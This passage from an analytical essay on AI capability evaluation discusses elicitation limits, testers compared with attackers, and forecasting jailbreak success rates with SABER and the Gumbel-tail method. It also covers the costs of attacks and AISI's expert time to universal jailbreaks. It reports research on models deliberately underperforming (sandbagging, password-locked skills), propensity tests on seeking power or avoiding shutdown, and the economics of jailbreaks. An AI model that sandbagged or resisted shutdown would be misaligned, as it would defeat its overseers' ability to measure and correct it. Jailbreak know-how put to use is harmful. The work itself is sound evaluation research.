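The point at which agents stop improving can also shift as newer models come out. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens in the 2024 study, but the newer models in AISI's hacking tests were still improving at a hundred times that number. The blogger joelbkr makes a similar point in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* about PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers. People scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The shorter limit for agents may have been reasonable in April 2025, when the best models stopped improving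 after a few hours.

A flat curve can come from the test itself, for example if the software limits the number of turns or handles a long history badly. Even a real plateau can have more than one cause. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 probably because it wasn't capable enough and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

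A sounder rule is to try a different kind of change once results plateau. METR did this with Opus 4.5 by changing both the scaffold and the token limit. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which involve checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its compute increases. That would show whether more tokens help, but not whether untried tools or training would. AISI and Irregular also suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. This avoids waste but doesn't give an upper bound on capability, because a model may still solve new tasks at a higher cost.

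The safety margin has to cover whatever testers have not tried. Past gains can help set its size, but they vary too much between tests for one margin to suit them all. A larger token budget made the leading models' hacking horizon seven times as long but barely raised HealthBench scores. Newer models also tend to gain more from extra tokens, so a margin based on last year's model may be too small for this year's.

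### Comparing testers with attackers

Testers can get something closer to an upper bound by considering only the set-ups that real attackers could use. If the testers have at least as much skill, time, computing power and access as the attackers, the attackers should do no better. For example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and are probably more skilled. The contractors couldn't match everyone who experiments with AI models, but they can use any techniques those people publish.

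This argument works best when the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Since techniques improve, a developer has to repeat the tests and be ready to restrict the model if the results get worse. The developer can do this while the weights stay on its servers. Once the weights are public or stolen, the testers would have to anticipate every technique that anyone might later invent.

Testers who are as good as each attacker can still report too low a result, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the testers and each of nine attackers are equally good, work independently and never tie. Each of the ten is equally likely to get the best result, so there is a 90% chance that at least one attacker beats the testers. To have an even chance of getting the best result, the testers must be as good as all nine attackers combined.

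The number of testers can also be misleading, because testers spread their effort over many goals. If 100 people work for 20 days on 1,000 goals, they spend an average of two person-days on each, while one attacker who works on a single goal for two months spends about 40.

A recent case suggests how much effort a small group can put into one flaw. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* describes three security researchers who spent two months and less than $3,000 worth of tokens using a flaw in an image-processing library against several companies. They were working legally and had a version of Claude reserved for vetted professionals, so their results don't show what an anonymous criminal could do. But many criminal groups could spend as much time and money, and a benchmark that allows two hours and one attempt per flaw doesn't measure what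 that much effort can achieve.

AISI distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. A team of excellent prompt writers might have more elicitation skill and computing power than a rogue biologist and still miss something the biologist would notice, because the biologist knows which questions to ask. The argument that testers will outdo attackers therefore holds up fairly well for lone amateurs, but it is much less convincing for states and organised groups, which may have more skill, knowledge and computing power than the testers.

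### Models that underperform on purpose

The discussion so far assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might instead do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This weakens the bound more than an ordinary fault does, because every prompt, tool and extra attempt can fail for the same reason, in which case a thousand failures provide little more information than one.

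To study this problem, researchers train models to hide a skill. A password-locked model performs well only if its prompt contains a password. The researchers know what the model can do with the password, so they can measure the elicitation gap directly by trying to recover the skill without it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the skill, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow area. Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for good answers, also often worked but was less reliable.

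In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the hidden skill harder to recover. They adapted circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing, to protect the skill until someone gave the password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the full ability of both the ordinary password-locked models and the new ones. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, failed on both. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered what the new models could do, so a tester who relied on prompting would have got a figure that was too low. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

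These experiments show that fine-tuning can remove a lock that people built. A model that learned on its own to hide its abilities might hide them differently. Fine-tuning counters sandbagging only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks and is penalised for it. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the rest. If the model underperforms on just one task, and that task is in the test half, training would never correct the behaviour. Human demonstrations can also be worse than the model's best work, so the model learns to imitate a weaker performance. With reinforcement learning, a model could avoid ever trying its most effective strategies, so training would never reward them.

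Testers can look for indirect signs that a result is too low, such as a score far below the trend for similar models, or a model that fails easy tasks but solves hard ones. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, which is reassuring. But Anthropic also found that the model is among its best at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

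Open refusals are easier to handle because testers can count them and try again with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even though the tests aimed to measure ability without safety filters. The success totals count these refusals as ordinary failures.

### Attackers who don't exist

A developer could respond to all these problems by giving experts unlimited tokens, full access to the weights and a model with no safeguards, but the result might then reflect resources that no real attacker has and needlessly keep a useful model off the market. METR (2024) designed its example protocol to avoid being overly conservative, and its *Autonomy Evals Guide* describes the protocol as an attempt to balance safety against cost.

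ExploitGym provides some support for this worry. When Wang and colleagues switched the standard defences back on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. With ordinary prompts and OpenAI's default safety filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. Someone who read only the original totals would overestimate what an ordinary customer could do to well-defended software.

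The worry that testing overstates what attackers could do is most convincing where testers have access that attackers can't get, such as the ability to fine-tune a model that is available only through its developer's website. It is less convincing where testers just use more tokens. On two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator. An attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average.

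The lower ExploitGym totals may also understate what the models can do. Nobody in that test tried to get around OpenAI's filters, as a determined attacker would. The 45 successes against standard defences came from retrying only the tasks that Mythos Preview had already solved within two hours, so they exclude exploits that took it longer, up to six hours, to find.

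## Predicting the result of a larger search from a smaller one

Attackers can often make more attempts than testers can. A popular chatbot receives more queries in a day than any test contains, while measuring ASR@1000 directly on 159 harmful requests requires collecting and judging 159,000 outputs. The unbiased estimator of ASR@k needs at least k attempts at each goal, so testers who have made fewer than k have to extrapolate.

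Researchers have proposed methods for two versions of this problem. SABER predicts how many goals an attacker will achieve given more attempts at each. The Gumbel-tail method predicts how dangerous the worst of many different queries will be.

### SABER

ASR@N, the success rate after N attempts at each goal, depends on how the chances of success vary between goals. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe that variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, fix the curve's shape. The share of goals with a chance of success near p is proportional to

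p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

When p is close to zero, only α matters much. The share of goals with p below a small value ε is roughly proportional to ε^α.

After N attempts, most of the goals that remain unbroken have a chance of success below about 1/N on each attempt. Making ten times as many attempts lowers that threshold tenfold, which divides the share of unbroken goals by about 10^α. This halves the share if α is 0.3 and cuts it to a quarter if α is 0.6.

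To use SABER, a tester makes n attempts at every goal, typically 100, and counts the successes. A computer then finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. Under a Beta distribution, the probability of c successes in n attempts is

C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where B is a standard mathematical function called the beta function. Fitting the counts directly is better than treating c/n as each goal's true chance, because c/n is very noisy when n is small. The tester then puts α into the formula

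ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The formula comes from averaging (1 − p)^N, the chance that N attempts all fail, over the Beta distribution. For large N this average is close to a constant times N^(−α). Dividing its value at N by its value at n cancels the constant, which contains β. The tester has already measured ASR@n, so α is the only fitted parameter in the formula.

Suppose 100 attempts per goal achieve 40% of the goals. With α = 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or 70%. With α = 0.6, it is 85%.

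The same formula can be turned round to give the number of attempts needed to reach a target:

N = n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − target)]^(1/α)

Reaching 90% in this example would take about 39,000 attempts per goal if α is 0.3, but only about 2,000 if α is 0.6. The success rate therefore rises faster when α is larger. Feng and colleagues write that risk rises rapidly when α is small, but their own formula and data contradict this. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called Text Augmentation (fitted α of 0.37) had a lower one-attempt success rate than one called ADV-LLM (fitted α of 0.16), but it was ahead by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

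Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that −log(ASR@N) in best-of-N attacks falls roughly as a power of N. SABER's formula takes the same form when ASR@N is close to 1, with α as the exponent.

### How well SABER predicted 1,000 attempts

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They used all twelve combinations of three automated attackers, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. In each combination they made 10,000 attempts at every request, so they knew the real ASR@1000. They then fitted SABER to only 100 randomly drawn attempts per request, and repeated this five times.

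SABER's predictions missed the real ASR@1000 by 1.66 percentage points on average, while a naive estimate missed by 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the twelve published results average 1.66.)

The naive estimate is a weak baseline. It puts c/n into the plug-in formula, so a goal with no successes in 100 attempts gets a per-attempt chance of success of zero and is predicted never to be broken. A goal with even one success gets a chance of 1%, which makes success within 1,000 attempts practically certain. The naive prediction for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost exactly the measured result for 100, and its 12-point error is how much the success rate grew between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

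A more serious alternative is to plot the success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this often goes wrong. The points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also straighten only after more attempts than the tester made. On mathematics, programming and jailbreak data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, the straight line often predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a Beta distribution to success counts, as SABER later did, and this method's predictions were the closest to the real results across their models and datasets.

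Kazdan and colleagues also allocate attempts differently, giving the next one to whichever problem has the fewest successes so far. This directs more attempts to hard problems, where the difference between a 0.1% and a 0.01% chance of success greatly affects the predicted pass@1000. Learning whether an easier problem has a 25% or a 75% chance doesn't help the prediction, because the model will almost certainly solve it within 1,000 attempts either way.

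There is good evidence that a Beta fit can predict the success rate at about ten times as many attempts as the tester made, at least for attacks that succeed often. SABER's test provides much less evidence about robust models, because the real ASR@1000 was about 88% or higher in ten of the twelve combinations. When the real rate is 98%, a prediction can be at most two points too high. Feng and colleagues didn't test the most expensive frontier models because of cost.

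Attacks on robust models also yield too few successes for a good fit. For example, Anthropic's stored attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded so rarely that a very wide range of values of α would be consistent with the results. If no attacks succeed, a tester can still calculate an upper bound on the success rate but cannot use SABER, because there are no successes to fit.

Another concern is that SABER's average prediction was usually too low. It fell short in nine of the twelve combinations, was too high in two and was exact in one. The largest miss was 6 points, for Text Augmentation against GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the real figure was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave its cause to later work.

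They also provide a confidence interval, calculated by putting the highest and lowest plausible values of α into the formula. In the example with an ASR@100 of 40%, an α between 0.2 and 0.4 would give a range of 62% to 76% for 1,000 attempts. This interval allows for chance variation in the fit of α, but not for the possibility that the chances of success don't follow a Beta distribution. In a statistical check of the Beta assumption, nine of the twelve combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed.

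The choice of judge affected the result more than the forecast error did. With the same attacker and model, the two judges' measured ASR@1000 differed by 4.1 points on average, and by 9.6 points for Text Augmentation against Llama 3.1 8B. SABER predicts the success rate under a given judge after more attempts, so its forecast includes that judge's false successes.

### Goals that can never be achieved

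A Beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, so SABER's prediction always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. In the running example, though, no method works on Goal 4. In a long list with the same proportions as Method C's row, three quarters of the goals would have a 1% chance per attempt and the rest would be impossible. The ASR@100 would be 47.5%. The best-fitting Beta distribution has an α of about 2.7, and SABER would predict an ASR@1000 of more than 97%, while the true figure would be 75%.

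To correct for this, Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π of impossible goals to the model, so that the predicted success rate levels off at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate. Suppose the last quarter of the goals had a 0.1% chance of success per attempt instead of being impossible. About 90% of them would still show no success in 100 attempts, so the test results would look almost the same. Yet 1,000 attempts at each would achieve 63% of them and bring the overall ASR to 91% instead of 75%.

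More attempts at the unbroken goals would help separate these cases. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a list in which half the problems had a 30% chance of success and half were impossible. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts were too high when they divided the attempts evenly, but quickly converged on the correct value of one half when they concentrated the attempts on unsolved problems.

Allowing for impossible goals in the forecasting model can also make the forecast worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, fitted such a version to three models, but it gave success rates below those they had already measured at 100 attempts, so they drew no forecast from it. SABER's main formula can't fail this way because it starts from the measured ASR@n, but the growth it predicts from that point can still be wrong.

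Real models differ greatly in how many goals remain unbroken after a long search. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak to five open-weight models. They collected one output per request with randomness turned off, then 10,000 per request with it on.

| Model | Requests with a harmful output, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
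|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge marked these outputs, so some of the successes may be false, but the large differences between models are still informative. For Llama 3.2 1B, impossible requests are hardly a concern. For Phi-4 and Olmo 3, most requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts, and these results don't show which of them are impossible and which would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. A forecast for a million attempts would depend almost entirely on that unknown split.

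### The Gumbel-tail method

SABER deals with repeated attempts at a known list of goals. A company releasing a chatbot must also consider that millions of people will phrase their requests differently, and that one phrasing may work far better than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues developed the Gumbel-tail method for this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

The method uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output to a fixed prompt shows the behaviour tested for. This is more informative than a record of successes and failures, because two queries that failed every time can have very different probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion.

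Estimating such small chances by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token as it writes, so a tester with access to those probabilities can calculate the sentence's probability in a single pass. The result doesn't include the probability that the model would give the same information in other words.

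Suppose the tester has elicitation probabilities for 1,000 queries. The next step is to convert each probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. The tester takes the ten highest scores and pairs each with the share of queries that reach it, which is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on. The method assumes that these points lie close to a straight line when the share is on a logarithmic scale:

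log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = a × ψ + b

The tester fits a and b to the ten points and extends the line to a share of, say, 1 in 100,000. The tester then converts the score at that point back into a probability, which is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. One type, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail that is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues give an informal argument, but no proof, for expecting a Gumbel distribution here.

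A straight line means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. −log₁₀ p has then shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter, the forecast is that one query in 10,000 has a probability of at least 10^−2.25, or 0.56%, and one in 100,000 has at least 10^−1.69, or about 2%.

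### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the forecast tail to estimate three quantities:

- worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries;
- behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%;
- aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once.

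The aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk and behaviour frequency are low. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the aggregate risk is 63%. The worst-query risk is only 0.001%, and the behaviour frequency is zero for any threshold above that. A company that can't tolerate a single failure would probably see one, even though an attacker would find no prompt that works reliably.

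To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. These models all date from 2024, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to current systems.

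The Gumbel-tail method's forecast of the worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues compared the method with a log-normal fit, which models all the scores with a bell curve instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence.

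They measured average errors on a logarithmic scale. Converted into factors, the errors were roughly as follows.

| Measure | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50 | 240 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

An average error of a factor of 50 is surprising when 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both results describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method was therefore usually roughly right but badly wrong in a sizeable minority of cases. The probabilities were so small that even errors by a large factor made little absolute difference, and the average error in the worst-query risk was less than 2 percentage points.

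With 1,000 queries instead of 100, the average error in worst-query risk fell by a factor of nearly five, while the log-normal fit barely improved. This is consistent with the ten highest of 100 scores often not being far enough into the tail to show its shape.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 outputs for each query and checked whether each output contained a key term for the topic. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. An output can contain a key term and still be useless, so this check is only an approximate measure of harm.

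In another experiment they applied the method to propensity. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an assistant and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. The errors were closer, at 14 and 18 points, when no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The model's answers to a questionnaire may also not match what it would do as an agent.

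### When deployment queries differ from test queries

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and simulated deployment queries from the same source. They didn't study what happens when the sources differ, and even a shared source doesn't guarantee a representative sample.

Suppose one query in 5,000 belongs to a rare type with an elicitation probability of 50%, and all other queries are nearly harmless. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of including none of the rare type. If it includes none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and a line fitted through them leaves out the risk from the rare type. A deployment with 100,000 queries would contain about 20 of the rare type.

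In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the Gumbel-tail method on real user prompts labeled toxic in the dataset. The risk score was the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast for a small Qwen model was too low by a factor of about 60.

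This looks inconsistent with the 34% rate of underestimates that Jones and colleagues reported, but Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis suggests how both results can be right. The usual way of assigning shares to the ten highest scores makes the fitted line too steep on average, so the forecast tends to be too high if the tail really is straight. The forecast can still be too low if the tail bends so that extreme scores are more common than the line predicts, or if the test contains no queries of some rare and dangerous type. The balance between these errors depends on the model and the queries, so mild overestimates on one set of queries don't show that the method will overestimate on another.

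Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 3.2 while changing the model very little. But the developer needs a large set of training queries, and the training helps only if that set includes the dangerous types of query. They also warn that training against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer. For example, the model might produce the harmful content later in its reply, where a score based on the first word would not detect it.

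Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewordings of a single query, not intended as attacks, could change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. A tester who measures one wording of each request therefore learns little about the other wordings that users will try. Testing several wordings of each request would be more informative, but it multiplies the number of tests.

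The paper's main contribution is a way to use fewer outputs, called importance sampling. The tester samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which produces harmful outputs more often, and then weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the original was a hundred times less likely to produce a given harmful output, that output counts as one hundredth of a success. Importance sampling matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. The tester needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use the method on a model available only through a company's website.

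Angell and colleagues also combined these more efficient estimates with extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case harm on queries they had not measured. This is encouraging and goes beyond the single target sentences that Jones and colleagues mostly relied on. The method still needs a test set that contains the dangerous types of query.

### Attackers who learn and longer forecasts

Both methods assume that later attempts resemble earlier ones. That assumption fails if an attacker learns from refusals or reads about a new jailbreak halfway through. In the SABER example with an α of 0.3, the success rate rises from 40% after 100 attempts to 70% after 1,000. If the attacker instead discovers, after 100 attempts, a technique that reliably works on half of the remaining goals, the success rate reaches 70% on the next attempt.

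Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt their prompts, and Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt. A forecast for an attacker who does adapt would have to be based on how results improve with search length across many complete searches.

A forecast's reliability also depends on how far it extrapolates. SABER's main test extrapolated tenfold, and the Gumbel-tail tests extrapolated at most 900-fold for worst-query risk. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because longer forecasts also cover more types of query that the test never sampled. A type that occurs once in ten million queries, for example, would hardly ever affect a forecast for 90,000 queries but would appear about a hundred times in a billion. Kazdan and colleagues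 are more cautious about their own method, and note that developers may need to predict several orders of magnitude beyond the 10,000 attempts per problem in their data.

Testers can check part of a forecast with data they already have. If they have 100 attempts at each goal, they can fit SABER to ten attempts per goal and see whether it predicts the measured ASR@100. If they have elicitation probabilities for 100,000 queries, they can fit the Gumbel-tail line to 1,000 and compare its forecast with the rest. Failing this check is a strong reason not to publish the forecast, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will hold for larger searches.

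## The cost of the search and what a failed search shows

In the SABER example, achieving 90% of the goals would take about 39,000 attempts per goal if α is 0.3 and about 2,000 if α is 0.6. At $0.50 an attempt, that is roughly $19,500 or $1,000 per goal. A criminal who expects to make $5,000 from each goal would pay $1,000 but not $19,500, so a forecast of what a long search could find is of limited use without an estimate of what the search would cost.

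Cost can enter a headline figure as a cap on the search, as the horizontal axis of a curve, or as the headline itself.

### Caps and curves

With a cap, testers limit the search in advance and report the success rate they reach within that limit. ExploitGym, for example, capped time at two hours. Caps make it easy to compare models, but readers need to see the cap next to the result. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate that the length of hacking task leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months, "given a 2.5M token limit". The limit matters because AISI later found a steeper trend with a larger one.

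A token limit also leaves untested what a model could do with more tokens. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its earlier simulated networks, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that performance was still rising at that limit.

With a curve, testers don't have to settle on one cap. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed a curve of this kind in *Show Your Work*, a paper about machine-learning research, where people often train a model many times with different settings and publish only the best score. They recommended reporting the expected best score for each number of tries. If F(v) is the share of recorded scores at or below v, and G(v) is the share strictly below v, the expected best of n random tries is

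Σ v × [F(v)^n − G(v)^n]

with one term for each distinct score v. F(v)^n is the chance that none of the n tries beats v. Subtracting G(v)^n removes the cases where every try fell short of v, which leaves the chance that v is the best score.

Suppose five jailbreak prompts succeed on 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 60% of goals. One prompt picked at random succeeds on 28% of goals on average, and the formula gives 36.8% for the best of two. These figures describe a small search better than the 60% that a tester would normally report. The formula's estimate is slightly too low because it allows the same prompt to be picked twice, whereas picking two different prompts gives 39%. ASR@k is the special case of this curve in which every score is 0 or 1, and its plug-in formula has the same fault.

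Dodge and colleagues found several published comparisons in which the researchers would have reached a different conclusion with more or less computation. The conclusion in the running example also depends on the budget, because Method C overtakes Method A at the 41st attempt, or $20.50 per goal. If longer prompts raised the cost of each Method C attempt to $2, it would still overtake at the 41st attempt, but that would cost $82 per goal. When methods differ in cost per attempt, the horizontal axis should show money or time instead of attempts.

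Comparing how many tokens two methods need to reach the same success rate can be more informative than comparing their success rates at the same token budget. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a better agent scaffold raised one model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. It also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic scaffold needed, which would cut an attacker's price for that success rate to roughly an eighth. A curve plotted against tokens doesn't include the two weeks AISI spent developing the scaffold.

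These curves can't rise above the highest score in the record, because they describe only smaller versions of the search the testers made. Estimating the result of a larger search requires a forecast. The curves also assume that people try set-ups in random order, so an expert who starts with the most promising prompt will do better at small budgets than the curve shows.

### What the first success costs

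If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. At $0.50 an attempt, the running example gives these prices:

| | Best method | Attempts expected | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | A | 5 | $2.50 |
| Goal 2 | B | 10 | $5 |
| Goal 3 | C | 100 | $50 |
| Goal 4 | none | never succeeds | no finite cost |

An attacker pays these prices only if they already know which method to use. Someone who rotates through all three methods on Goal 3 will need 300 attempts on average, at a cost of $150.

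The table also leaves out the cost of inventing the methods. Suppose an expert spent $3,000 worth of time finding Method A. The inventor's first success on Goal 1 then costs $3,002.50 on average, while someone who copies the method from a web forum pays $2.50. The $3,000 is a fixed cost, which somebody pays once, and the $2.50 is a marginal cost, which each attacker pays for each success. For m successes, the inventor's average cost is

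3,000/m + 2.50

or $32.50 each for 100 successes. Method C also works on Goal 1, at $50 per success, so an attacker who already has Method C would save $47.50 per success by inventing Method A. The invention would pay for itself at the 64th success. A lone attacker with one target would never bother, but a group selling access to thousands of customers would.

The $3,000 indicates how hard it is for the first attacker to break the model, and the $2.50 indicates how exposed the model is to later attackers once the method is public. A developer who can detect and block the method quickly can prevent most attackers from breaking the model for $2.50.

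### Searches that stop early

Real searches end when the money runs out, so some costs are known only to exceed the budget. Statisticians call such values censored. Leaving them out can make a model look cheap to break, and the effect is strongest when the testers spend least. Suppose testers search for a success on Goal 3 with Method C many times over, stopping each search at the first success or at the cap:

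| Cap on each search | Searches that succeed | Mean cost of successful searches | Total spending per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 18% | $5 | $50 |
| $50 | 63% | $21 | $50 |
| $500 | nearly 100% | $50 | $50 |

With a cap of $10 per search, every recorded success cost $10 or less, so the mean cost of the successes can't come near the true mean of $50. Dividing total spending, including spending on failed searches, by the number of successes gives the right answer at every cap.

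That remedy works for a single goal with a steady chance of success, but not for a list that contains impossible goals. If testers search all four goals with the best method for each, total spending per success is about $34 with a $50 cap and $186 with a $500 cap. Most of the increase is money spent on Goal 4. These figures don't approach a true average as the cap rises, because one of the four costs is infinite.

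Medians are less sensitive to extreme values but have a similar problem. The median of the four expected costs is between $5 and $50. Leaving out Goal 4 because nobody achieved it lowers the median to $5. Adding two more impossible goals to the original four means that half the goals have no finite cost, so the median exceeds any budget. The safest summary is the share of goals achieved at each level of spending, with unachieved goals included in the denominator.

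If testers put different amounts of effort into different goals, they can use survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who leave a trial before it ends. Each goal counts in the denominator only while testers are still working on it. This method is sound if testers stopped for reasons unrelated to how hard the goal was, such as the end of a contract. If they gave up on the goals that looked hopeless, the remaining goals are the easier ones and the estimated success rate will be too high.

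Stopping at the first success also inflates reported success rates. A tester who first succeeds on attempt T might report a rate of 1/T. When the true rate is 1%, these reports average 4.7%, because a lucky success on the first or second attempt counts as 100% or 50%. AISI has released a tool called optstop that instead ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, and continues where uncertainty is high.

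### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

AISI's best-known safeguard figure is the expert time needed to get a universal jailbreak working. Its red team took 10 minutes on one leading model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The UK government announced this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

In both tests, experts from the same institute tried requests about biological misuse and found an attack that made the model comply at a high rate. AISI says the two attacks performed similarly. But the red team broke the first model in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, and had to develop a new one for the second, which took seven hours. In the terms of the running example, the team was a copier in the first test and an inventor in the second. If somebody published the second attack and the developer did nothing about it, the next person might also need only minutes.

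The ratio also rests on a single search time for each of two unnamed models. If, as a rough approximation, a red-teamer has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour, two equally robust models would produce a gap of 40-fold or more in the observed direction about once in 41 pairs of tests, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to about 1,600. The direction of the change is therefore much better established than its size. Even the direction would be less certain if AISI had picked this pair from many because the contrast was large.

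The choice of requests can affect the time needed to jailbreak a model as much as six months of progress. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's red teaming, Davies (2025) reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold difference. For recent models from different companies, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" and says AISI is working on better ones.

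He also points out that attackers have become more sophisticated whenever defences improved. If AISI's team was more skilled by the time it tested the second model, the 40-fold figure understates the improvement, because the team would have needed even longer with its earlier skills. AISI expects novices to take far longer than experts to develop a comparable attack, so the hours don't show how long an ordinary user would need. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that compliance may not indicate risk, because the measure doesn't check whether the model's information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

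Automation makes expert hours a less stable unit. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developing such a technique takes expert time, but running it again mostly takes computation and access to the model. The reported hours could therefore fall sharply in a later test even if the safeguards hadn't changed. Publishing the number of queries and the computing cost alongside the hours would help to distinguish better attack tools from weaker safeguards.

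### The $168 network attack

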